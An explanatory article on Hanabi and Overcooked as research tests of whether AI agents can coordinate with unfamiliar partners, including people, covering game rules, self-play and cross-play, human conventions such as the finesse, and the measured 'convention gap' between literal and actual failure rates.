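# Playing with human partners: Hanabi and Overcooked as tests of cooperative AI

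## The two games and the problem of an unfamiliar partner

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, designed by Antoine Bauza and first published in 2010. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which players run a kitchen against the clock. AI researchers use both games (Overcooked in a simplified form) to test whether a program can cooperate with a partner it has never played with, especially a person.

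Programs became superhuman at Go and poker largely by playing against themselves. In a game with a shared score, the same method tends to produce teams that play very well together but do badly when a stranger replaces one of the players.

### The rules of Hanabi

In Hanabi, the players are absent-minded firework makers who have mixed up their powders, fuses and rockets just before the show, according to the story given with the rules by the French publisher, Cocktail Games (2016). The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. With two players, each holds five cards, turned so that only the partner can see the faces.

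On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the eight hint tokens that the team shares.
- Discard a card. This brings back one token, so players may not do it while they still have all eight.
- Play a card. If it is the next card in its colour, it goes on the stack and earns a point. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

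After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack with its 5 also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete (25 points, the maximum), when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that some shuffles make 25 points impossible, however well the team plays.

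In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) use an example position to illustrate a single turn. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so a red 2 or a blue 4 would be a good play. From earlier hints, the player to move knows that one of their cards is red or blue and is not a 1. They have no information about their other cards. Subtracting the cards they can see on the table, in the discard pile and in the partner's hand leaves eight candidates: one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two copies of blue 4. Three of the eight would succeed, so playing the card works with probability 3/8 and loses a life with probability 5/8. The player could instead discard it to recover a token, but if it is a 5, the team loses the only copy and can no longer reach 25. They could also use a token to give a hint about the partner's hand and leave the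 card for later.

Hanabi players have too few hint tokens to tell each other everything about their cards. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) counts at most 29 hints in a game: eight at the start, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. The team has 25 cards to play and would need to know both the colour and the rank of each. Although one hint can cover several cards, the literal information in the hints is not enough to identify them all.

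Researchers score a lost game in two ways. If a team has played 18 cards successfully and then loses its third life, it gets 0 under strict scoring, which follows the published rules, and 18 under partial scoring. A team can therefore lose many games and still have a respectable average under partial scoring. Bard and colleagues use strict scoring and note that the choice probably matters little for a team of identical programs, which never misread each other, but a great deal for a team of strangers.

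### The rules of Overcooked-AI

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version, Overcooked-AI, because they wanted a game in which coordination was hard but standard learning algorithms still worked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). The kitchen is a small grid. To make an onion soup, the players fetch three onions from a dispenser, one at a time, and put them in a pot. The soup cooks for 20 timesteps, and each game in the researchers' tests lasted 400. A player then brings a dish, takes the soup out of the pot and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players a reward of 20, no matter who did the work.

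In Overcooked, both players act at the same time. At every timestep, each picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with what is in front of them. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) specifies that if both players head for the same square, neither moves. This rule causes much of the frustration in narrow kitchens.

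Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, which later researchers adopted as the standard set. The descriptions below also draw on *BCR-DRL* (2024), a paper on training agents to work with human partners.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the pair has to manage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | One small shared space; either player can do every step | Keeping out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate areas with different access to ingredients, pots and serving | Each taking the job that their side makes easier |
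| Coordination Ring | A small room with an obstacle in the middle | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Separate areas, neither with everything a soup requires | Handing items across, since neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a counter | Noticing that passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round |

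Overcooked is difficult in two ways, and a player can be good at handling one and very bad at the other. In the Cramped Room layout, the two players mostly have to avoid collisions. In Forced Coordination, they cannot collide, and success depends entirely on a joint plan.

### What each player cannot see

In Hanabi, a player can see their partner's cards but not their own cards or the order of the deck. Together, the two players see every card that has been drawn, because each sees the ones hidden from the other. Most research does not test whether players can remember hints, because the software that Bard and colleagues released gives a program, by default, a running record of what past hints have established about each card.

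Standard Overcooked is fully observable, as Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, stress. Both players see the whole kitchen, each other's positions, what each is carrying and what is in the pots. The only thing missing is what the partner intends to do next. (Gessler and colleagues' own version of the game adds facts that one player has and the other lacks.)

Two players can fail to coordinate even when they see everything relevant except each other's plans. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages when one pot of soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The human is standing near the dishes and the cooked soup. The best plan for this layout is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the program fetches a dish and delivers the soup. But the human will probably pick up a dish. A program designed for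 an optimal partner will go for a dish too, leaving nobody to add the onion.

If a player knew exactly how their partner would behave, standard Overcooked would hold no secrets at all. Hanabi still would.

### The formal model

Researchers describe both games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. "Markov" means that the current state and the players' actions determine the odds of what happens next. "Decentralised" means that each player chooses alone, and "partially observable" means that each may see only part of the state. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with the following ingredients.

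| Symbol | Meaning | In Hanabi | In standard Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | Possible states | Hands, deck, stacks, discards, tokens, lives | Positions, carried items, counters, pots |
| n | Number of players | 2 here | 2 |
| Aⁱ | Actions of player i | Hint, discard, play | Four moves, stay, interact |
| Oⁱ | What player i observes | All but their own hand and the deck | The whole state |
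| T | Chances of each next state | Effect of the action, plus the card drawn | Movement, collisions, cooking |
| R | Reward shared by all | Points for cards played | 20 per soup |

The last three parts of the definition are a distribution ρ₀ over starting states (the shuffle, for instance), a horizon H (the number of steps), and a discount factor γ, which can make later rewards count less.

By time t, player i has built up a history τⁱₜ = (oⁱ₀, aⁱ₀, …, oⁱₜ) of everything they have observed and done. A policy πⁱ is the rule by which the player chooses an action from that history; it gives each possible action a probability. Two policies together form a joint policy π = (π¹, π²), and its value is the expected return

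J(π¹, π²) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1,

where aₜ is the pair of actions at time t. With γ = 1 this is simply the average total reward.

Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but small games. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with very few players, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Researchers instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. In the usual form, self-play, one program controls both seats and adjusts both policies to raise J. The self-play return of a joint policy is the score its two policies earn when they play together, J(π¹, π²).

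Cross-play pairs halves that did not train together. Take two joint policies A and B from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define their cross-play return as

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ],

the average over the two ways of seating them. With ten runs one can fill in a ten-by-ten table of scores. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, the other cells hold the cross-play scores, and the difference between the two averages measures how much the agents depend on having trained with their partner.

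In most papers the runs differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. This test, called inter-seed cross-play, is easy to run but weak. Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient. Agents that cannot play with others trained by the same method are unlikely to play well with a stranger, but success shows only that they can play with partners trained the same way. The test also leaves out the small differences that would arise if separate engineers each wrote the method themselves. Wolski and colleagues checked whether such differences matter for Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices in training. They trained 176 policies from 22 variants of the code in Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points with each other and agents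 from different variants averaged 4.85, so in this case varying only the seed gave nearly the same score. The result covers one method in one game, and it leaves open how these agents would do with partners built on another principle, let alone with people.

### Why competition is safer than cooperation

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Such a game has a value v, the result the first player can guarantee against the best possible defence. An optimal policy for the first player secures at least v against any opponent, and an optimal policy for the second player holds any opponent to at most v. When two such policies play each other, the result is therefore v, even if they come from different training runs. They also form an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone, which is why Bard and colleagues call the equilibria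 of these games interchangeable. Trained programs only approximate optimal policies, but the same reasoning explains why a Go program doesn't need to know anything about its human opponent. If the person makes a mistake, the program does better than expected.

A shared score removes this protection. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two toy games. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch where it expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program picks the branch where a good partner would get them both 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

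Two agents can fail together even when each plays its part in a perfect joint policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine robots that meet head-on and pass safely only if both swerve right or both swerve left. Self-play will settle on one side at random and score perfectly, but robots from separate runs will crash half the time. If J is the expected score and A and B are pairs trained in separate runs, J(A¹, A²) and J(B¹, B²) can both be the maximum while J(A¹, B²) is very low.

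The robots' rule about which way to swerve is a convention, a shared rule that the game does not require. The robots have only two conventions to choose from, while Hanabi players have an enormous number, because any hint can mean almost anything as long as both players agree on it. Hanabi also has bad equilibria, such as the one Bard and colleagues mention in which nobody tries to communicate through hints and nobody pays attention to them. No player can improve the outcome alone, because the others would ignore any signals that player sent.

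### Two names for playing with strangers

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the older of the two research problems, ad hoc teamwork, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They asked for an agent that can join teammates it does not know, the way a footballer joins a pick-up game abroad without speaking the language. To test a candidate, they proposed drawing a team from a pool of competent agents, replacing one member with the candidate and recording the score, then repeating this with many teams to compare candidates. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list the problem's three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate in advance, it cannot change how its teammates work, and everyone shares an objective.

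Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination a decade later, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They imagined several companies building self-driving cars that will have to interact on the road. The companies may agree on a learning method but not on the policies it produces, and the question is which method they should choose. The partner is again a stranger, but one trained by the same method to work with strangers. Treutlein and colleagues later suggested a stricter rule, under which the designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

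A small game from Hu and colleagues shows how different the two problems can be. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine indistinguishable levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents always settle on one of the nine. As Treutlein and colleagues observe, the best ad hoc teammate for a population of such agents picks at random among the nine, and so scores about 0.11 on average. Two agents designed for zero-shot coordination both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out, and score 0.9 every time. But one of these agents scores nothing with a self-play partner, so which policy is better depends on the partner.

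Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues classify it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards, while Hu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because the partners have prepared for it. Many others use "zero-shot" loosely for any first game with a new partner. A human partner fits the strict definition badly, since nobody trained the person with the same algorithm. Treutlein and colleagues defend the definition on the grounds that independent training stands in for the independent reasoning people often use to coordinate. Dizdarević and colleagues, who are interested in human partners, call their own work ad hoc teamwork, which seems the more natural label. Online Hanabi players who have never met have often studied the same written system, the H-group conventions, and Chirra and colleagues say the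 standard formulation of zero-shot coordination leaves out this situation.

### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark in 2019, when programs had already mastered the classic competitive games. They wanted a game that combined cooperation, hidden information and restricted communication. Many earlier experiments let agents exchange messages freely, but in Hanabi every hint uses up a token and a turn, so players have to get extra meaning out of ordinary moves. Bard and colleagues argued that people do this through theory of mind, which means reasoning about what another player knows, believes and intends. They gave informal but persuasive evidence that beginners start signalling playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they have only partly identified because they assume their partner had a reason for the hint.

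"The Hanabi Challenge" sets two challenges. In the first, one learning process controls all the players and tries to maximise their joint score, with training either limited to 100 million steps or unlimited. The best learned two-player agent at the time, the Bayesian Action Decoder, averaged 23.92 points, ahead of 22.99 for SmartBot, the best hand-written program. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a later method that averages 24.61 out of a possible 25, which leaves little room for improvement.

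The second challenge is ad hoc team play, in which the agent joins teammates from a pool it has never played with. Before the game, it may study ten games that those teammates played among themselves. It then plays a single game, and the experimenters wipe its memory before the next trial. This is easier than strict zero-shot coordination, where the agent gets no record of its partner's behaviour.

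In their first attempt, Bard and colleagues used agents that ignored the sample games, so they measured only whether the agents' habits happened to match. They tested ten agents from separate runs of one algorithm and one from a different algorithm. In two-player games, each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply when the agents played with each other, in some cases to practically zero. The researchers also paired their learned agents with SmartBot, which was designed for a partner that follows the same rules. SmartBot crashed in every game because its partner made moves that SmartBot's programmer had assumed no one would make.

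## How a hint in Hanabi says more than its literal content

When a Hanabi player points to a card and says it is red, the literal content of the hint is that the card is one of the ten red cards in a deck of fifty. The partner can also ask why the player used a scarce token on this hint instead of another. If the most likely reason is that the card can be played now, the partner may play it without learning its rank.

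### Which cards remain possible

Players can work out the literal part by counting. In the earlier example, where a player knew only that a card was red or blue and not a 1, three of the eight remaining candidates would succeed. Fukushima and colleagues call the chance that the play fails, here 5/8, the literal failure probability.

The example is easy because the player knows nothing about the rest of their hand. Usually a hint about one card also affects what the others can be, so the calculation has to run over whole hands. Let x be one way of filling the hand that agrees with every hint so far. Let m_v be the number of copies of card v that the player cannot see, and n_v(x) the number of copies that x uses. The weight of x is

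W(x) = Π_v m_v (m_v − 1) ⋯ (m_v − n_v(x) + 1),

which counts the ways of drawing that hand from the unseen cards. With two blue 4s unseen, for instance, a hand containing three of them gets weight zero. The literal failure probability of a card is then

p̂ = (total weight of the hands in which the card fails) / (total weight of all the hands).

A computer can calculate the literal probability exactly at every turn. People often can't, as *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* describes. A player who learns that a card is not white, green, yellow or blue may not consciously register that it must be red. They may then miss that every red 2 is accounted for, so another 2 in their hand cannot be red. The literal probability therefore assumes perfect counting, and a real player who relied on counting alone would probably do somewhat worse.

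### Why the partner chose this hint

Suppose that in the same position the partner now gives a hint that eliminates none of the eight candidates, say by pointing to a green card elsewhere in the player's hand. Counting still gives a 3/8 chance of success. But suppose the player also knows the partner's habits: this partner gives that hint 80% of the time when the red-or-blue card is playable and 20% of the time when it is not. (Both rates are invented for illustration.) Bayes' rule combines the count with the habit:

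P(playable | hint) = (3/8 × 0.8) / (3/8 × 0.8 + 5/8 × 0.2) = 0.300 / 0.425 ≈ 0.71.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If the partner is four times as likely to give the hint when the card is playable as when it is unplayable, the hint multiplies the odds of success by four, from 3:5 to 12:5. If the partner were equally likely to give the hint in both cases, the chance of success would stay at 3/8. If they gave it more often when the card was unplayable, the hint would lower that chance.

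The difficulty is that these rates depend on the receiver. A sensible partner chooses a hint for its effect, so they must predict how the receiver will read it, and the receiver must work out what the partner predicted. One can write this as a ladder. Receiver R₀ reads hints literally and plays only cards that are certain to succeed. Hinter H₁ chooses the best hints for R₀. Receiver R₁ knows this and updates accordingly,

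R₁(card | hint) ∝ H₁(hint | card) × P(card),

after which H₂ chooses hints for R₁, and so on. Linguists use a model of this form, the Rational Speech Acts framework, to explain how listeners get more from a sentence than its words.

The ladder sometimes produces a useful inference. R₀ needs to know both the colour and the rank of most cards before playing them, so H₁ gives hints about cards that are worth playing soon. R₁ can therefore infer that a hinted card is probably playable, and needs only one hint where R₀ needed two. The green hint, however, does nothing to make R₀ play the red-or-blue card, so H₁ has no reason to prefer it when that card is playable, and R₁ learns nothing from it. If both players had agreed that a green hint means "play your oldest card", the partner would give it only when that was good advice, and the receiver would be right to follow it. Two strangers cannot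 work out which of these situations they are in by reasoning about each other, so they need a convention.

### Conventions among people

Players adopt some conventions without formally agreeing on them. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls learning the game at a summer mathematics camp, where the players had little strategy beyond playing from left to right, treating a hint as an instruction to play every card it touched, and occasionally playing a card that nobody had hinted. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives two more examples of rules that groups settle on: preferring hints that identify playable cards, and discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Both seem natural, but either can backfire if one player does not follow it.

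Other conventions are much more arbitrary. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) points out that players could agree that a hint of a particular colour means the card in a particular slot is playable. Nobody could guess such a rule from watching a hint or two.

*The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023), a qualitative study, catalogues the conventions that people use in the game. Fukushima and colleagues see an overlap between those rules and three possible explanations for their own data: playing the newest card, hinting only cards that the team will eventually play, and reading meaning into the timing of a hint.

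The most elaborate written system belongs to the H-Group, a community that began in February 2016 and plays on the website Hanab Live. Its members wrote their conventions down because the list was getting long, according to the H-Group's *About* page. Newcomers start with *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour. The group calls a hint a clue, and calls a player's oldest unhinted card the chop, because it is next in line to be discarded. The H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* sets out how a player should normally read a hint:

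1. Find the card that the hint is about, its focus. If the hint touches the chop, the focus is the chop. Otherwise it is the leftmost card that the hint touches for the first time.
2. Decide whether the hint means "play" or "save". A save hint can only go to the chop, and only for a 5, a 2 with no duplicate in sight, or a card whose loss would rule out a perfect score. Any other hint promises that the focus is playable.
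3. Assume that the other cards touched will be useful eventually. The group calls this the good touch principle.

These rules can make a hint much more informative. Suppose the red stack is at 1, no other red card is visible, and a player is told that their newest card is red. Nine red cards are unaccounted for and two of them are 2s, so the hint's literal content gives a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, that the card is playable. A player who follows the three steps will assume it is the red 2 and play it, unless one of the system's more advanced moves applies.

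The best known of those moves is the finesse, in which a player gets a partner to play a card that no hint has touched. The H-Group's page *The Finesse* gives an example for three or more players. The red stack needs a 3. Alice tells Cathy which of Cathy's cards are red, and the hint touches a red 4. Bob, who plays next, can see that card. Under the rules Alice has just promised that it is playable, but it isn't, because the red 3 hasn't been played. If Alice has not made a mistake, somebody must hold the red 3. Bob sees no hinted card in anyone else's hand that could be it, and he has no hinted cards himself, so he concludes that Alice means his leftmost unhinted card. He plays it blind, and it is the red 3. Cathy sees Bob make this otherwise reckless play straight after the hint and works out that her red card must be the next one up. She then plays the red 4, so one hint token has produced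 two points.

Bob could have gone wrong in two ways. If he had held a hinted card that might have been the red 3, he would have had to play that card first under the group's rules (a prompt). If he had discarded instead of playing at once, Cathy would have believed that her own card was the red 3 and might have lost a life by playing it. The group therefore treats a finesse as urgent. In a two-player game, the receiver holds both the hinted card and the card to be played blind. For example, a hint that a card is a 4, when no stack is ready for a 4, can mean that the receiver should play a different card first.

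The system also includes the bluff, a finesse in which the promise is false. Bob plays his leftmost card expecting a red 3, but it is a different playable card. Bluffs could easily make everyone's reasoning unreliable, so the H-Group limits which cards and players they can involve.

### Three programs and their human partners

A programmer who wants a Hanabi agent to work with people could try to teach it such a system. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, instead relied on expectations that most people bring to any conversation. They drew on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that speakers normally try to be relevant and clear, and that listeners assume they do. In their example, a player holds four red cards, none of them playable. Telling the player that all four are red conveys a lot of literal information, but a person is likely to conclude that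 one of them should be played.

The three agents tested follow the same order of priorities. Each plays a card it can identify as playable, otherwise discards one it can identify as useless, otherwise gives a hint, and otherwise discards another card.

Outer, a program based on an earlier one by Hirotaka Osawa, hints at playable cards when it can and otherwise gives random hints. It does not account for how its partner might interpret its hints.

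Intentional first assigns a goal to each of the partner's cards: play, discard, possibly discard, or keep. For each of the five colours and five ranks it could name, it then predicts that the partner will play a touched card if it could be playable given what they know, otherwise discard it if it could be expendable, and leave untouched cards alone. The program rejects any hint that would lead to a wrong play or a harmful discard. It scores the rest at 3 points for each useful play, 2 for discarding a useless card and 1 for discarding an expendable one, and gives the hint with the highest total.

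Full chooses hints in the same way and also applies the prediction rule to itself. When its partner hints at a card that might be playable, Full takes the hint as an instruction and plays the card, even if the play could fail.

Both programs stop very low on the ladder. They assume a partner with one fixed way of reading hints, and do not consider what that partner might believe about them. In simulations of 10,000 games per pairing, Eger and colleagues recorded these average scores, under partial scoring:

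| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| Intentional | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Full | 6.9 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Two copies of Intentional do slightly worse than two copies of Outer, because they give meaningful hints but don't interpret the ones they receive. Full and Outer make the worst pair, because Full looks for an instruction in every hint and some of Outer's hints are random.

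The researchers recruited 224 people, mostly keen board gamers, through social media and gaming forums. Each person played a first game with one of the three programs, assigned at random, without being told which. People scored significantly higher with Intentional than with Outer, and also higher than with Full (p = 0.03). They scored higher with Full than with Outer, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Scores varied more with Full. Its most common scores were slightly higher than Intentional's, but many games went badly. This fits Full's design, since it risks losing lives by acting on its interpretation of a stranger's hints.

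Participants could then play as many more games as they liked, each with a randomly chosen program. Over all 1,211 games, Full clearly beat Outer, but the difference between Full and Intentional was no longer significant. Scores with Full rose slightly with practice, while scores with Outer fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect purposeful hints and that Outer then disappointed them. The people who kept playing chose to do so, so these trends are weaker evidence than the results of the first games. Participants also found Full the most fun to play with, according to NC State, the researchers' university.

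### The convention gap

Scores show that people did better with programs that hint with a purpose, but not how much of their success came from reading beyond the literal content. Fukushima and colleagues measured this more directly. For each of N plays they computed the literal failure probability p̂ᵢ and recorded the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it succeeded. The convention gap is

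gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

the failure rate that counting predicts minus the actual one. If a player makes eight plays like the one in the worked example, counting predicts five failures. If only two fail, the gap is 62.5 − 25 = 37.5 percentage points.

The researchers proved that over many games the gap tends to zero under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they produce. A partner who picks one of the receiver's cards at random and names its colour or its rank would qualify.
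- The receiver acts only on what the game has shown them, with no chat, peeking or memory of the same shuffle.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the Bayes example. Under the second condition, every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record was equally likely to produce the partner's actions. The likelihood ratio between any two such arrangements is therefore 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and p̂ is the true chance of failure. So if the shuffle is fair and the receiver has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information. As a check, the researchers simulated partners that satisfy all three conditions and found a gap of −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays.

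They then applied the measure to three collections of two-player games. The first came from Hanab Live and had 425 games between people after the researchers removed unfinished games and suspected bots. The second contains games between people and programs from the public record of the experiment by Eger and colleagues, which has grown to 2,040 games. The third contains simulated games among seven simple rule-based programs, none identical to the three that people played with.

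| Who made the plays | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with programs | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| – with Intentional | | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

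The figure for pairs of programs needs careful interpretation because in 82% of their plays the card was certain to succeed, and such plays always have a gap of zero, whatever the partner meant. On plays that were not certain to succeed, the gap was −3.5 points for the programs and +45.2 for the human pairs.

Human pairs also passed over cards that looked safer. Fukushima and colleagues calculate that if the pairs had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6% of those plays would have failed, three times the actual rate. Most of the gap between literal risk and actual failures came from cards that a single hint had touched, which made up 65% of the plays. Based on literal risk, 41.1% of these would be expected to fail, but only 5.5% did.

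The strongest evidence is the difference between partners. People took about the same literal risk with all three programs, yet they failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The experiment's software picked the program at random for each game, and the difference also appears within individuals: among people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer, 22 had a larger gap with Full and none had a smaller one. Outer's hints were informative, eliminating 39% of the candidate identities across the receiver's hand, slightly more than the other programs' hints did. But the cards they touched were less often playable, and when a person's next move after an Outer hint was to play a card, the play failed 31% of the time, against about 8% with Full or Intentional.

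When their partner was a program, people also misplayed cards that no hint had touched more often than card counting predicted. They failed on 84% of such plays, compared with a predicted 72%. Human pairs failed on 22%, compared with a predicted 69%. A player who expects a finesse, or trusts a partner to warn them, will lose lives with a program that neither finesses nor warns, though the records cannot show what these players were thinking.

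A positive gap does not prove that two players share a convention. In one simulation, the gap was 15.5 points when one player simply hinted at playable cards and the other played whatever the hint pointed to. This could be called a very basic convention, but the receiver does not reason about intent. The gap also does not measure how much information passed between the players or how well they played. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays, and 15.4% of those plays failed. Intentional had a gap of zero on its own plays, but they almost never failed, and of the three agents it gave its human partners the best average score under strict scoring (12.1, against 2.9 with Outer). A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because a very cautious player will have one even when the partner's hints carry a lot of information.

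Comparing human pairs with people playing alongside programs is also less reliable than comparing the three programs with each other. The two groups of players came from different websites, and those on Hanab Live belong to a community that teaches conventions. In the experiment with programs, two enthusiasts made 53% of the human plays, although giving every participant equal weight lowers the gap only from 16.4 to 14.6.

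### Where the extra meaning sits

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. It compares the Hanab Live players with agents trained by off-belief learning, which starts with an agent that reads hints literally and builds further levels that read more into them. The gap reaches 21.7 points at the highest level.

People and agents look similar in the most common situations. When a player immediately acts on a card whose colour their partner has just named, the gap is +40.9 for people and +40.3 for the highest-level agent. Both seem to treat a colour hint as a signal to play, even though its literal content gives no information about the card's rank.

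People and agents differ in how they respond to hints that point to one card but mean another. The researchers found 193 cases in which a person played a card that had received no hints immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on card counting, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did, which is the pattern a finesse would produce. The agents hardly ever make such plays, and when they do, their predicted and actual failure rates are almost the same.

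The timing also differs a little. The gap peaks at nearly 40 points in the middle of the game for both people and the higher-level agents. In the first five turns, it is already +18.3 points for people, compared with +6.8 for the highest-level agent.

To measure how much conventions contribute to the score, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain plays by the agents and compared scores on the same decks. Forbidding both players to respond immediately to a colour hint lowered the average score of 24.1 by 2.0 points, because the agents mostly played the same cards a turn later. Forbidding them ever to play a card known only by its colour lowered it by 5.8. The losses from blocking eight smaller categories of play one at a time added up to 0.8 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.8, so one convention can partly substitute for another. The agents might have found more substitutes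 if they had been retrained under the restrictions. The researchers could not run the same test on the finesse because the agents use it too rarely for a ban to matter.

The human results held up in a second collection of 1,752 games, which had a gap of +27.6 points and almost the same profile across situations. Those games come from the same website, so they confirm how this community plays but are little evidence of how other people play, such as a family at home. Within the community, familiarity with a particular partner made only a modest difference. The gap was +26.6 points for pairs with at least five games together in the data, and +22.1 for near-strangers, who appeared together once and had at most two games each in the whole collection. The gap between near-strangers was probably still this large because they had learned the same written system before they met.

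## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with other partners

Programs trained by self-play also develop conventions, but each pair forms its own during training, and a new partner has no written system to study.

### How self-play settles on a convention

A much simplified piece of Hanabi shows how this happens. One player sees whether the partner's newest card is playable or useless, which are equally likely, and can hint "red" or "blue". Both hints are legal, and neither literally indicates whether the card is playable. The partner then plays or discards the card. The pair gets +1 for playing a playable card or discarding a useless one, and −1 otherwise.

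Four numbers describe the pair's behaviour. The hinter says "red" with probability p when the card is playable and q when it is useless. The receiver plays the card with probability r after "red" and s after "blue". The expected score works out as

J = (p − q)(r − s).

An untrained pair acts at random, so all four numbers are ½ and J is 0. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. By chance, the receiver starts to play slightly more often after "red" than after "blue", say r − s = 0.02.
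2. Saying "red" for playable cards now pays the hinter slightly better than saying "blue", so p rises and q falls.
3. "Red" has become real evidence that the card is playable, so the receiver does better by raising r and lowering s.
4. Each change strengthens the incentive for the other, until p = r = 1 and q = s = 0. "Red" now means "play your newest card", and J is 1.

If the receiver had happened to play slightly more often after "blue", the same steps would have ended with "red" meaning "discard your newest card", and J would again be 1. If the hinter from one of these pairs plays with the receiver from the other, they get every card wrong, and J = 1 × (−1) = −1.

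Bard and colleagues found that Hanabi agents from separate training runs learned very different conventions, even when their final scores were similar. One agent used colour hints to indicate that its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Agents also differed in which card a rank hint marked as playable. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) found that 30 self-play runs with different random starting points did not all arrive at compatible conventions even in Tiny Hanabi, a toy version in which chance deals one of two hands.

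### Scores with a familiar partner and with a stranger

With a partner that shares its conventions, a program can play two-player Hanabi almost perfectly. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) raised the best average score from 24.08 to 24.61 out of 25 with a method called SPARTA. The players start from a shared blueprint, a complete policy for both seats produced through self-play. On its turn, the searching player lists the hands it could be holding and rules out any that would have made a partner following the blueprint act differently. It then simulates the rest of the game many times for each possible move and picks the move with the highest average score.

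This works only if the partner follows the blueprint. If both players search independently, each departs from the blueprint and the other draws false conclusions from its moves. Lerer and colleagues report that such pairs do poorly. So in their full version, each player also reruns the partner's search, with the same random seed, for every hand the partner might be looking at. At the start of a game there can be nearly 10 million possible hands, so the players agree in advance on a limit. With a limit of 10,000, they can search on 86% of turns.

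The two players that scored 24.61 share a blueprint, a search procedure and even their random numbers. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), SPARTA again averaged 24.61, with a perfect 25 in 75.46% of games, and a newer search method averaged 24.62.

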